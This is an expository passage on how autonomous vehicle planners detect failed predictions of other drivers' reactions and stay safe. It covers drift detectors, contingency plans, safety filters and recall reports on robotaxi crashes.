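Instead of judging the inputs, a detector can track how wrong the predictions turn out to be. A common method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". It keeps a score *S*, which starts at zero, and updates it after each new error *e*:

*S* ← max(0, *S* + ln(*g*(*e*)/*f*(*e*)))

Here *f*(*e*) is the probability density of that error in familiar conditions, and *g*(*e*) is its density in unfamiliar ones. Suppose errors average 0.5 metres in familiar conditions and 1.5 metres in unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in both. An error of 1.5 metres then adds 2 to the score, and an error of 0.5 metres subtracts 2. With a threshold of 5, three 1.5-metre errors in a row raise the alarm, while a 0.5-metre error cancels out a single 1.5-metre one.

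Errors also vary in ordinary driving. Guo and Su found that these errors fall into a low-error mode and a high-error mode, and that the high-error mode made up 6% to 42% of the data. A single threshold is either too sensitive in busy traffic or too slow on an open road, so their detector estimates the current mode from the errors and uses a separate threshold for each mode. In their example, the number of vehicles and their speeds barely changed when the mode changed, which is another reason to doubt checks based only on the scene.

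Guo and Su (2026) describe their next detector in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*. It checks pairs of consecutive errors, so it can also react when errors start switching between small and large more often than usual. They tested it on three sets of recorded traffic. The table shows how often familiar driving set off the alarm when the threshold was low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar cases.

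| Traffic | 2026 detector | 2025 detector | Best detector that judged each error separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway (NGSIM) | 24% | 36% | 57% |
| Mixed urban (nuScenes) | 31% | 43% | 65% |
| Dense urban (ApolloScape) | 39% | 51% | 73% |

The improvement is clear, but these rates are still too high for a car that has to act on every alarm. If one motorway case in a thousand were unfamiliar, the 2026 detector would raise about 250 false alarms for every real one. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the detector would miss more unfamiliar cases and take longer to catch the rest.

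#### How late the alarm comes

The 2025 detector took 8.2 steps to raise an alarm when it had advance information about what unfamiliar errors would look like, and 12.4 steps when it did not. Its false alarm rate was about 0.035, or roughly one false alarm every 29 steps by the paper's definition. In a separate test on simulated errors, it took 11.2 steps to raise an alarm and gave a false alarm only about every 2,200 steps, so the false alarm rate depends heavily on the test.

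The 2026 paper reports a delay of 17.5 steps for the new detector and 26.9 for the old one, with a mean time to false alarm of "≈ 2" in unstated units. If the 2 is a base-10 logarithm, as in one of the 2025 tables, false alarms occurred about every 100 steps. A delay of 17.5 steps is also hard to reconcile with an algorithm that checks its score once every 50 errors, though the program may have used overlapping blocks.

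Neither paper gives the duration of a step. A delay of 8 to 12 steps is about a second at ten steps per second, but 4 to 6 seconds at two steps per second. On the slip road, a driver who does not yield would be about half a metre too far forward after the shorter delay and at least 4 metres too far forward after the longer one.

The real delay may be longer. These detectors use the average error over a whole forecast, which can't be calculated for a three-second forecast until the three seconds have passed. A detector could use only the first part of each forecast, but the errors are smallest there. Zhang and colleagues also estimate that drivers take about a second to perceive and react, so for the first second after the ego car starts to move over, the other driver's motion reveals little about whether they will yield.

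A running test can catch the driver with the phone, which the other detectors miss, but only after the driver has failed to brake. It can miss a sudden refusal to yield if the cars meet before enough prediction errors have accumulated.

It is also unclear how well these results apply to refusals. To create unfamiliar cases for the 2026 tests, Guo and Su shifted recorded trajectories by about half a metre on average, which raised the average prediction error from 1.17 to 2.89 metres. They did not change how anyone reacted to the ego car. They also did not connect either detector to a planner, so the tests do not show how many distance violations an alarm would prevent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends judging monitors by missed failures, false alarms, warning time and the downsides of intervening, the last of which has not been measured here.

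### Keeping plans near the data

The planner can also avoid unfamiliar plans. Seo and colleagues treat strong disagreement between models as a failure, just like a collision. Their program works out which states would lead to either failure and overrides any action that heads towards one of those states.

In a simulated test of this, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed 41% of the time with no safety filter, 30% with a filter that covered only known failures, and 20% with a filter that also covered disagreement. The last filter intervened in 38% of actions, compared with 7% for the filter that covered only known failures, and the share of unfinished attempts rose from 1% to 8%.

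When the filter used the models' total uncertainty instead of their disagreement, failures fell slightly further, to 18%, but 28% of attempts were unfinished. Total uncertainty includes randomness that more data would not remove. In a merge, a filter like that might reject almost any plan whose success depends on whether a driver yields, even if the model correctly estimates how likely the driver is to yield.

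*Skill-JEPA* (2026) draws the planner's first candidates from a distribution trained to match the actions in the data. The paper proves that the model's error on those candidates is at most its error on the training actions plus a penalty for any mismatch between the two distributions. However, the result covers only one prediction step, and it no longer applies directly once the planner starts refining its candidates. This is a serious limit because refinement tends to lead the planner to plans whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

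*INTERACT* restricts refinement directly by penalizing moves away from the plans used for prediction. When Distelzweig and colleagues removed the penalty, the planner made more progress, but its score for keeping a safe time to collision fell by 6.3 points on a set of difficult scenarios and by 6.7 points on lane changes. Making the penalty five times its usual size reduced progress by 2.5 points on the difficult scenarios and did not improve safety further. The penalty keeps a plan close to one that the predictor has already evaluated, but that original plan may be unlike anything in the training data.

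In the constructed merge, limiting the planner to recorded levels of firmness gives *a* = 1 and a true gap of 9 metres. That is safe, but it excludes *a* = 1.25, which is quicker and still leaves the required 8 metres. If the ramp were so short that the car needed a firmness of 1.2, the planner would find no plan even though a safe one exists. The restriction may also exclude hard braking and sharp swerves, which are rare in ordinary recordings but sometimes the best way to avoid a crash. It also doesn't prevent the planner from choosing a familiar plan that is unsafe because the other driver is inattentive.

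### Prediction errors that do not matter

A planner that raised an alarm after every large prediction error would often do so needlessly. If the model wrongly predicts that a parked car will turn, the error may be several metres and still not change the ego car's best plan. But a half-metre error about the driver behind the gap can cause a constraint violation if the plan has no margin. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) makes the same point with two equally wrong predictions, one for a car that turns away and one for a car that crosses the ego car's path.

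Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, proposed measuring *regret* instead. After a drive, their program finds the plan that would have scored best given what everyone else actually did. The regret is how much higher that plan would have scored than the one the robot carried out. A wrong prediction adds no regret if it did not lead to a worse choice.

Raw scores are hard to compare between scenes. In one simulated scene, the car crashed after predicting that a stopped truck would pull away. In another, it swerved sharply to avoid nearby traffic. In raw scores, the crash had a regret of 11.4 and the swerve 11.7, which makes the crash look slightly less serious. The researchers therefore convert scores into probabilities, with each extra point making a plan about 2.7 times as likely. Regret is then the best plan's probability minus the executed plan's, which is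 0.56 for the crash and 0.34 for the swerve.

That order is more sensible, but I think it is partly luck. A plan that scores 11 points below the best has almost no probability, so in both scenes the regret is almost equal to the best plan's probability. The crash ranks higher because its best plan stood out more from the alternatives. Adding near-copies of that plan to the candidates would lower the regret without making the crash any less serious.

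#### What the experiment found

The main experiment used 96 simulated drives of 20 seconds each, with a predictor that took the ego vehicle's plan as input. The researchers picked the 20 drives with the highest regret and the 20 with the largest average prediction error. Only 7 drives were in both groups. In one drive with a large error but low regret, the model kept predicting that a faraway vehicle would change lanes.

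They then retrained part of the predictor on different sets of drives and tested it on new ones, including three with high regret. The table shows the average collision cost in those three.

| Drives used for retraining | Collision cost |
|---|---|
| None | 10.8 |
| 20 with the lowest regret | 7.5 |
| 20 chosen at random | 7.2 |
| 20 with the highest regret | 3.8 |
| All 76 available | 1.2 |

High-regret drives were more useful than the same number of random ones. The paper also calls them competitive with the full set, which seems generous because their collision cost was about three times as high. With only three test drives, none of these differences is very certain.

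Regret can miss errors in predicted reactions because it keeps the other agents' motion fixed. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a driver will refuse to yield, so the ego car waits on the ramp. The driver then has no reason to open a gap, so none appears. Given that motion, waiting looks like the best choice and the regret is zero, even though the driver would have made room if the car had tried to merge.

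Regret also cannot serve directly as a live alarm, because calculating it requires knowing what the other agents did. Nakamura and colleagues suggested using high-regret drives to develop monitors that anticipate such failures. The 2025 filter by Nakamura, Bajcsy and Seo runs live, but it measures disagreement between models, not regret. The 2025 survey describes newer measures that weight prediction errors by their effect on the ego plan. A live version for merging could compare the latest prediction error with the plan's remaining slack and ignore errors that leave the gap wide enough.

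### Relying less on the model as confidence falls

A planner can also reduce its reliance on the response model gradually, rather than through an on-off alarm. The planner in *Driving is a Game* adjusts learned forecasts to allow for reactions. It controls its reliance on these adjustments with a confidence *c* for each surrounding car. Distelzweig and colleagues define *c* as the probability that the adjusted forecast describes the car's motion better than the original one. The planner updates *c* by comparing both forecasts with where the car actually went.

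The adjustment multiplies the weight of each possible trajectory by exp(*cR*), where *R* is a score for how well that trajectory suits the car, given what the others are likely to do. The expected reactions have their full effect when *c* is near 1, but when *c* is zero the weights do not change, so the planner uses the original forecast.

Suppose the adjusted forecast for the slip road is that the driver will yield, and the original is that the driver will keep a constant speed. The planner starts with 50% confidence in the adjusted forecast and allows for a standard deviation of half a metre. After one second the two forecasts differ by only half a metre, so if the driver keeps a constant speed, the confidence falls to just 38%. After two seconds they differ by 2 metres, and a second update lowers the confidence to 0.02%, but by then the ego car may already be partly in the lane.

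The confidence *c* also measures only how well one forecast predicts the driver compared with the other. If the driver does something neither forecast predicted, and both are equally wrong, *c* doesn't change. Even when *c* is zero, the planner relies on a learned forecast, which may also be wrong.

Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, describes planners that become more cautious when the model fits badly. In one demonstration, a person walking towards a goal stepped around a spill that the robot's model left out. As the person moved away from the predicted path, the robot lowered its confidence in the model and predicted a wider range of positions. A quadcopter using this method avoided a pedestrian who turned unexpectedly, while one with fixed high confidence collided.

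For a car entering a roundabout, Bajcsy starts from the full set of states in which the other driver could force a collision. The planner uses a smaller set while the driver seems to be cooperating, and returns to the full set if the driver stops behaving as the model predicts. Returning to the full set is a stronger response than switching to another learned forecast, but it can be very restrictive. In one simulation, a planner that always used the full set abandoned a merge even though the other driver tended to cooperate.

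By contrast, the road-crossing planner of Börve and colleagues bases its caution on the number of recordings, so it does not rely less on the learned probabilities when the driver in front makes a surprising move.

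## What can keep a plan safe when the predicted reaction fails?

A warning that a driver is not yielding helps only if the ego car can still do something safe. Planners can keep a safe option open by preparing a separate continuation for each likely reaction, or by ruling out any action that would leave no safe manoeuvre.

### One start, several endings

A *contingency plan* starts with moves that suit every reaction the plan covers, then splits into one branch for each reaction. The controls must be identical on all branches until the *branching time*, because the planner's observations cannot identify the reaction before then. After that, each branch must satisfy the distance constraint only for its own reaction.

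In an invented example, the ego car is about to turn left across the path of an oncoming car, whose driver may or may not yield. If the ego car waits outside the junction until the other car has passed, the turn takes 8 seconds. The ego car could instead edge into the junction and monitor whether the driver yields. If the driver yields, the turn takes 4 seconds. If not, the ego car stops short of the oncoming lane, lets the other car pass and finishes in 8 seconds. If half of all drivers yield, this second plan takes 6 seconds on average.

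A single trajectory fixed in advance has to be safe whether or not the driver yields, so it takes 8 seconds. The ego car has to wait for the other car to pass even with no safety margin, and a larger margin makes the wait slightly longer. The contingency plan is faster because it lets the ego car act on what the driver does.

In 2021, Rhinehart and colleagues tested this idea in the driving simulator CARLA with left turns, right turns and overtaking. They trained a neural network on scripted drives in which the ego car started a manoeuvre, the other driver made room or refused, and the ego car then went ahead or held back. They ran each planner 30 times per manoeuvre, ten times at each of three new locations. The table shows the number of runs in which the ego car finished as quickly as an expert would and had no near-collision.

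| Planner | Left turns | Overtaking | Right turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingent | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Assumed control of both vehicles | 9 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Ignored its influence on the other driver | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The planner that assumed it controlled both vehicles nearly collided whenever the other driver refused to yield. In left turns, it did worse than a planner that had no model of the other car and had 16 fast, safe runs.

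The planner that ignored its influence on other drivers was slow but reached its destination in all 90 runs. The contingent planner reached it in 83, and the reported counts do not separate crashes from unfinished manoeuvres in the other seven. The other drivers followed the same kind of script in testing as in training, so the experiment shows the value of a branching plan when the response model is roughly right, but gives little evidence about what happens when the model is wrong.

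### When should the plan branch?

The planner of Rhinehart and colleagues can react at every step, but much of the later work fixes a branching time, when the plan splits into branches. *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2023) combines these branching plans with game theory, so each branch also accounts for how the other agents respond to the ego agent. It assumes that the other agents' true intentions will be clear at the branching time. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025) makes the same assumption explicit by setting the probability of one intention to 1 from then on.

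On the slip road, that assumption could easily fail. The positions of a driver who yields and one who keeps going differ by only half a metre after one second, and by 2 metres after two. If ordinary variation in driving has a standard deviation of half a metre, a planner that uses position alone would misjudge whether the driver is yielding 31% of the time after one second and 2% after two. A plan that branches after one second therefore relies on information the planner often won't have.

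Branching later is safer but more restrictive, because the shared part of the plan has to suit every reaction for longer. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways to choose when to branch. Some planners branch once the forecasts differ enough to tell apart. Others calculate the latest time when every branch can still continue safely, or optimise the branching time together with the trajectory. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) allows several branching times, which makes sense when one driver's intention becomes clear before another's.

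Learned planners have also adopted the branching structure. *CoPlanner* (2025) uses a generative network to produce several futures that share a short opening segment. It scores a plan by its unweighted average score across those futures, so one bad future among many may not rule the plan out.

#### Branching with and without reactions

*Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (Qi, Aori and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a branching planner's behaviour depends on its response model. Each planner was tested in 600 simulated merges, half with cautious drivers who tended to yield and half with aggressive drivers who did not. A worst-case planner merged in front of the other car in 1.0% of runs, a branching planner that ignored reactions in 4.6%, and a branching planner that modelled them in 24.6%.

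Two other planners also accounted for the information they could gain from the driver's response, and they merged in front in 43.0% and 47.3% of runs. In one run, the ego car accelerated briefly, then merged ahead once the driver yielded. Since only half the drivers were cautious, these planners probably merged in front in most of the runs where they could.

None of the planners collided, but the simulated drivers followed the same behaviour model that the most capable planners used, so the study did not test an unexpected reaction. The planner that updated its beliefs within the tree took 1.15 seconds on average to compute a plan, far longer than the simulation's 0.05-second steps. Qi and colleagues trained a small network to call this planner only when needed, and it did so in 1.4% of steps. The combined system merged in front about as often as the slow planner alone (44.8% of runs against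 43.0%), but still took 0.31 seconds on average to compute a plan.

A contingency plan also protects only against the reactions on its branches. If those branches cover a driver who yields and one who keeps going, the plan may have no safe continuation for a driver who starts to yield, looks at a phone and then speeds up again. The branches also don't guarantee safety after they end. As Zheng and colleagues explain, a planner can extend the protection by requiring every branch to end in a state from which a safe manoeuvre will always exist. Safety filters are also based on calculating those states.

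### How a safety filter works

A *safety filter* checks each action that a planner proposes and replaces it if it would leave the ego agent without a safe manoeuvre. One common kind works as follows:

1. Engineers choose the set of motions by the second agent that the filter must guard against.
2. A program marks every state that already breaks the distance constraint.
3. It then marks any state from which, whatever the ego agent does next, some motion in the set leads to a marked state. It repeats this until there are no more states to mark.
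4. On the road, the filter predicts where the planned action would lead. If that state is marked, or too close to a marked one, the filter substitutes a safe manoeuvre.

The unmarked states form the *safe set*. The calculation can be written as an equation for *V*(*x*), the smallest slack that the ego agent can guarantee from state *x* onwards:

*V*(*x*) = min{ *g*(*x*), max over *u*₁ of min over *u*₂ of *V*(*f*(*x*, *u*₁, *u*₂)) }

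Here *g*(*x*) is the slack in state *x*, and *f* gives the next state. The ego agent picks its action *u*₁ to maximize the guaranteed slack, and the second agent then picks the most harmful *u*₂ in the set. The safe set contains every state where *V* is at least zero.

#### The assumed motions set the level of caution

Suppose the ego car follows another car, both at 12 metres per second. The ego car can brake at up to 6 metres per second squared, which stops it in 12 metres. If we ignore reaction time, the gap it needs depends on how hard the filter assumes the car ahead might brake.

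| Hardest braking assumed for the car ahead (m/s²) | Its stopping distance (m) | Gap needed beyond the required distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 8 | 9 | 3 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Instant stop | 0 | 12 |

If the filter assumes the car ahead will brake at no more than 6 m/s² and it brakes at 8 m/s², the ego car can end up 3 metres too close, even though the filter worked as designed. Assuming the car ahead can stop instantly avoids this but always adds 12 metres to the gap, and in dense traffic another car would probably move into it. In a merge, a filter that guards against every physically possible motion can bring back the freezing-robot problem, where the planner finds no safe way forward and the car stops.

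*Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (Christie and Losey, 2025) describes a robot that plans for the worst human motion within some distance of the predicted one. The designer chooses that distance. In simulations with one to ten people, a smaller distance gave shorter paths when people moved as predicted but more collisions when they did not. The robot searches for the worst motion by random sampling, so it can also miss a dangerous motion within the chosen distance.

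Calculating the safe set exactly is practical only for small problems. With 100 values for each variable, a grid over five variables has 10 billion cells, and a grid over 18 variables has 10³⁶. For larger problems, researchers train a neural network to approximate *V*, but this loses the safety guarantee because the network may classify an unsafe state as safe.

### Narrowing the motions by inference

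A filter could be less cautious if it could rule out some motions after observing the second agent. A *belief-space* safety filter does this by tracking the probability of each hypothesis about the agent and ignoring motions that are possible only under unlikely hypotheses. It also accounts for how these probabilities will change, so it can rely on learning more later.

Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, tests such a filter on a simulated car that meets a person crossing the road. The person is either a pedestrian, who can cross at up to 2 metres per second in either direction, or a Segway rider, who can cross at up to 8 metres per second in one direction. The filter also considers nine possible destinations. It guards against a Segway rider's speeds only while the probability that the person is riding one is at least 20%.

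The filter guarantees safety as long as *V* is calculated exactly and the remaining set contains the person's actual motion at every step. Neither condition holds reliably in the experiment, because a neural network approximates *V* and the inference can be late or wrong.

In 1,000 trials, the simulated person followed a policy trained to make the car collide or leave the road. With the belief-space filter, the car stayed safe in 94.3% of trials and completed its task in 99.8%. With a learned filter that always guarded against the full set of motions, it stayed safe in 77.7% and completed its task in 37.6%.

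The belief-space filter kept the car safer even though it guarded against fewer motions. An exact worst-case filter would never fail from a state in its safe set, so the more cautious filter's failures must come from errors in its neural network or from starting positions that were already unsafe. The comparison shows that the belief-space filter was the better learned filter, but not that guarding against fewer motions improves safety in general.

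### When the inference removes the real motion

A wrong inference can make the filter stop guarding against the motion that then happens. Suppose the filter starts with a 50% probability that a person is a pedestrian and 50% that they are riding a Segway, and the first three observations are each twice as likely from a pedestrian. The probability of a Segway falls to 11%, so the filter drops the higher speeds. This could happen with a slow rider, because the inference in Hu's experiment is based on a Segway speed of about 4 metres per second, the middle of its range. If the rider then accelerates to 8 metres per second, they travel 4 metres in half a second at that speed, but the filter has allowed for only 1 metre.

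One fast movement could restore the Segway hypothesis, but perhaps too late. In the car-following example, a filter that has ruled out braking harder than 6 metres per second squared lets the ego car close up to the distance required for that limit. If the filter later readmits braking at 8, the required distance grows by 3 metres, and the ego car may not have time to drop back that far.

Hu measured how often such errors led to failure in 20,000 simulated encounters that started inside the learned safe set. The car failed in 438 of them. The inference wrongly excluded the person's motion at some point in 475 encounters, and the car failed in 338 (71%) of those. It failed in 100 (0.5%) of the other 19,525. These results give a statistical guarantee that at least 97.34% of such encounters are safe, with a 1 in 100,000 chance that the guarantee is wrong.

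Shrinking the safe set can raise the certified rate, but it makes the car more cautious everywhere. Hu instead trained a classifier to predict from the starting state whether the inference would stay correct throughout the encounter. The car uses the filter only when the classifier predicts that the inference will stay correct. On test data, the classifier rejected 4.67% of starting states and misclassified 0.92%.

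In 20,000 new encounters from the accepted states, failures fell to 107 and the certified rate rose to 99.21%. The classifier therefore made failures much rarer, but 101 of the remaining 107 still involved a wrong inference, with a motion that the filter had ruled out.

The certificate also depends on conditions that may not hold on a road. It applies to one fixed policy for the simulated person and assumes that the filter's interventions do not change how encounters develop. The tests of recalibrated margins showed that people may react differently once the car drives differently. Hu expects people less hostile than the trained adversary to cause no more failures than it does, which is plausible, but the guarantee does not cover it.

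For rejected states, Hu suggests handing control to a human driver or switching to a more conservative filter that is certified for that state. Both are easier before an encounter than during one. The basic procedure runs the classifier only at the start, though the car can repeat the check as it drives. If a later check fails, the car may already be in a state that is unsafe under the conservative filter.

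### Keeping a stopping plan

A planner can also keep one emergency plan available, without calculating a safe set for every possible state. Alsterda and Gerdes (2021), in *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Linear Time-Varying Systems*, optimise two trajectories together at every step, one to pursue the car's task and one to avoid a specified hazard. Both must begin with the same command, so the avoidance trajectory is still available after the car executes that command. They tested the method on a full-size automated vehicle with an obstacle that suddenly appeared in its path.

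*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies a similar idea to surrounding traffic. The main trajectory uses ordinary forecasts, while the backup trajectory guards against a wider set of motions that the planner estimates from observed driving. The car can then use an optimistic forecast without depending on it entirely.

On the slip road, the backup plan could be to stop before the ramp ends. At 4 metres per second, the ego car needs 4 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared. It can drift towards the lane to see whether the driver makes room, as long as it stays out of the lane and has at least 4 metres of ramp left. If the driver does not yield, the ego car brakes to a stop on the ramp.

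Once the car is in the lane, stopping is no longer safe by itself, because the driver behind would have to stop too. Zheng and colleagues point out that many guarantees for stopping plans assume that other road users follow traffic rules or some other model, and that an emergency stop could cause a collision if they do not. The merging car therefore needs a different backup at this point, such as speeding up into free space ahead.

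A backup plan also has to stay valid as the forecasts change. Prignoli, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Priority-Driven Safe Model Predictive Control Approach to Autonomous Driving Applications*, state the usual condition that new information must not make the constraints stricter. For another car, this means that the new set of possible positions at each future moment has to lie inside the old set. If it does, and the previous plan ends in a state that the automated car can safely maintain, the rest of that plan is still safe, so the planner always has at least one solution.

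A sudden cut-in that the planner had not considered possible breaks this condition. The other car moves outside its predicted set, and the stored plan may then lead to a collision.

### Relaxing constraints when no plan exists

Keeping a stopping plan available prevents the car from getting into a position with no way out, as long as others' motions stay within the range the planner assumes. When a planner has no solution, it can relax some of its constraints and try again, but whether this helps depends on which constraints it can give up.

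Comfort limits are the obvious constraints to relax when the predicted reaction fails. A car travelling at 12 metres per second needs 36 metres to stop if its planner limits braking to 2 metres per second squared for comfort. If the brakes can deliver 8, it can stop in 9 metres. If the car has 20 metres, relaxing the comfort limit gives it a safe plan. If it has only 8 metres, braking cannot keep the required distance. The solver could still return a plan if it were allowed to relax the distance constraint by a metre, but that plan would violate the required distance.

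Prignoli and colleagues therefore rank the constraints in advance and keep collision avoidance strict. Their planner first gives up the preferred following distance, a comfort buffer beyond the distance needed to avoid a collision. If that is not enough, it allows harder braking or, as a further option, a sharper lane change. It uses the lowest-ranked relaxation that makes the problem feasible.

They tested this in two simulated highway scenarios based on recorded traffic. In the first, another car cut in, and giving up the following distance was not enough at first, so the ego car also braked harder than its comfort limit. It returned to comfortable braking once the danger had passed. In the second, braking could not prevent a collision, so the ego car swerved into the left lane. The simulations considered only one other road user, so they do not show what would happen if that lane were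 occupied.

*Uncertainty-Responsive Safe MPC for Autonomous Driving in Dynamic Environments* (Quan, Falcone and Sjöberg) describes a simpler version with three driving modes, from comfortable to aggressive. When a car in the next lane unexpectedly began to change lanes, the planner could no longer guarantee a solution in the comfortable mode and switched to the next, more aggressive one.

These planners combine the two approaches. In normal driving, they keep a backup plan that uses only comfortable braking and steering, which leaves the car's remaining capability in reserve in case a prediction fails. The reserve covers only a limited error, and the guarantee that Prignoli and colleagues prove assumes that the forecast changes by no more than a set amount from one step to the next. If none of the relaxations works, their algorithm reports a failure and exits. A real car would still have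 to act, for example by braking as hard as it can, which may reduce the speed of a collision even if it cannot prevent one.

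## What do road crashes and safety standards show?

Nearly all the violations described so far happened in simulators or between model cars. Automated cars also crash on public roads, and in the United States their makers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In a few of these reports, and in one older company account, the maker attributes the problem at least partly to how its software predicted another road user's behavior.

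The companies wrote these accounts themselves and have an interest in presenting each crash as rare. They disclose what the software predicted, what the other vehicle did, and usually a little about the fix. They leave out whether the prediction came from a learned model and whether the planner used it in a distance constraint.

### A bus that kept going

On 14 February 2016, a Google test car in Mountain View, California, moved to the right of a wide lane to prepare for a turn, but sandbags were in its way. *Scenes from the streets* (2016), by Waymo, then Google's self-driving project, reports that the car let some vehicles pass, then angled back towards the middle of the lane at about 2 mph. A bus was approaching from behind at 15 mph. The software had detected the bus but predicted that it would yield because the car was ahead of it. The bus kept going, and the car hit its side.

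Nobody was hurt. The test driver had watched the bus in the mirror and, like the software, wrongly expected it to let the car in. The vehicles made contact three seconds later, according to Carrier Management's (2016) account of the crash report.

This crash is the closest on record to the slip-road merge, because the car moved into another driver's path expecting the driver to react. Google's engineers replayed the incident and thousands of variations in simulation, then changed the software to expect buses and other large vehicles to yield less often. This is a sensible correction to the average prediction for large vehicles, but some car drivers will also refuse to yield.

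Google had begun teaching its cars to hug the right side of wide lanes only several weeks earlier. A car that does so must sometimes rejoin the traffic beside it, so this change in the ego car's policy had made this kind of encounter more common. Google did not name the change as a cause.

### Avoiding the wrong motion

In two later crashes, the software predicted that the other driver would get in the way, and the attempt to avoid that driver led to the collision.

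The first involved Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, on 3 June 2022. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), a driverless car was turning left while an oncoming car approached at about 40 mph in a lane for buses and right turns with a 25 mph limit. The software predicted that the oncoming car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path. An emergency function braked hard to avoid a frontal crash. The other car then went straight and hit the Cruise car's right rear side. McFarland (2022), in *Cruise recalls its robotaxis after passenger injured in crash*, reported major damage and minor injuries to passengers.

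The police considered the speeding driver most at fault, and it was reasonable to predict a right turn from a right-turn lane. But the emergency braking also relied on a prediction, so it protected the car against only one of the two things the other driver might do.

Cruise first disabled left turns across oncoming traffic and reduced its service area. It then released an update that improved prediction "in various ways", and determined that the new software would have chosen a path that avoided the crash. Cruise counted one such crash in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across oncoming traffic. Because that count rests on a single crash, the true rate could be as high as about one in 26,000.

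Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a similar crash in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. A passenger car was approaching an empty robotaxi's lane, and the robotaxi's software predicted that the car would enter it. According to the company's statement in Fox Business' *Amazon's Zoox recalls robotaxi for software update after Las Vegas crash*, the robotaxi slowed and steered right, but the other car stopped and stayed in the shoulder lane. The robotaxi braked hard, but too late to avoid contact. No one was injured.

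The statement describes the other car as "quickly approaching", but Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes the problem as vehicles creeping out of driveways and then stopping. The report calls the prediction "inaccurately confident". That confidence matters because a planner that assigned a realistic probability to each outcome could have looked for a move that suited either, as contingency planning does.

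Zoox paused driverless operation, resumed it two days later where speeds stayed below 40 mph, and updated all 270 affected vehicles by 17 April. It did not disclose what the update changed.

In the merging examples, predicting that a driver will not yield is the cautious choice, and if the prediction is wrong, the ego car usually just misses a merge. This prediction is cautious only while the ego car stays out of the way. If the ego car steers or stops to avoid a predicted motion, it may end up in the space that the other car actually takes, so wrongly predicting either that the driver will yield or that the driver won't can cause a crash.

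### Unusual vehicles and shared software

Some mispredictions did not involve reactions to the ego car. On 23 March 2023, an articulated bus in San Francisco pulled out from a stop in front of a driverless Cruise car. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the rear section of the bus then hid the front section. The software inferred that the front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow, but the bus was slowing down. The car braked too late and hit the back of the bus.

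Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, called the bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable", according to Claims Journal (2023). The company updated its software two days after the crash and determined that the error would not recur, but did not explain the change. Another update had introduced the fault ten weeks earlier.

In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to a wrong prediction of the towed vehicle's motion. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. Waymo had updated its whole fleet by 12 January 2024 but gave no details of the update.

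The second contact is more worrying because cars in a fleet usually run the same predictor. If it fails for one car in a given situation, it will probably fail for the next car in that situation too. A risk estimate that treats each car's errors as independent does not account for this.

### A new predictor and a stopped school bus

Changing a predictor can also cause faults in other parts of the software. Waymo's cars have a feature that stops them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature caused no problems around stopped school buses until a release on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what others intend to do. After that, some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus wrongly registered that they were in the way and drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing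 or its stop arm out.

Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. By 17 November 2025, it had updated all affected vehicles to prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way. The predictor may still misjudge whether the car is blocking the bus, but that error should no longer make the car drive past.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA began a review of the recall because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix. The agency has not yet established why, so the later incidents may have had causes other than prediction.

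The closest thing to a new merging case in 2026 is a recall by Avride, whose automated cars carry a human supervisor. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists 16 crashes, some of which happened when the cars changed lanes into vehicles alongside them, and raises the possibility of "inappropriate assertiveness". However, Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) does not name prediction as the cause, so these crashes cannot count as evidence about it. The remedy is still relevant because it in effect adds rules about what the car may do. Avride restricted sideways manoeuvres and blocked lane changes when the software identifies a potential conflict.

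### Deriving a following distance

A rule can also set the distance between cars. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). For a car following another, RSS assumes only that the car ahead will never brake harder than a set limit, rather than forecasting what that car will do.

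Let *v* be the speed of the rear car and *w* the speed of the front car. The worst case allowed by the assumptions has three parts:

- The rear car's driver or software takes a time ρ to react, and the car may still be accelerating at up to *a*. In that time it travels up to *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² and reaches a speed of *v* + *a*ρ.
- The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. Stopping from any speed takes the square of that speed divided by twice the braking rate, so it travels up to (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*).
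- The front car brakes at a rate of at most *c* from the start, so it travels at least *w*²/(2*c*).

The initial gap must cover the difference between what the two cars travel:

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*c*)

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

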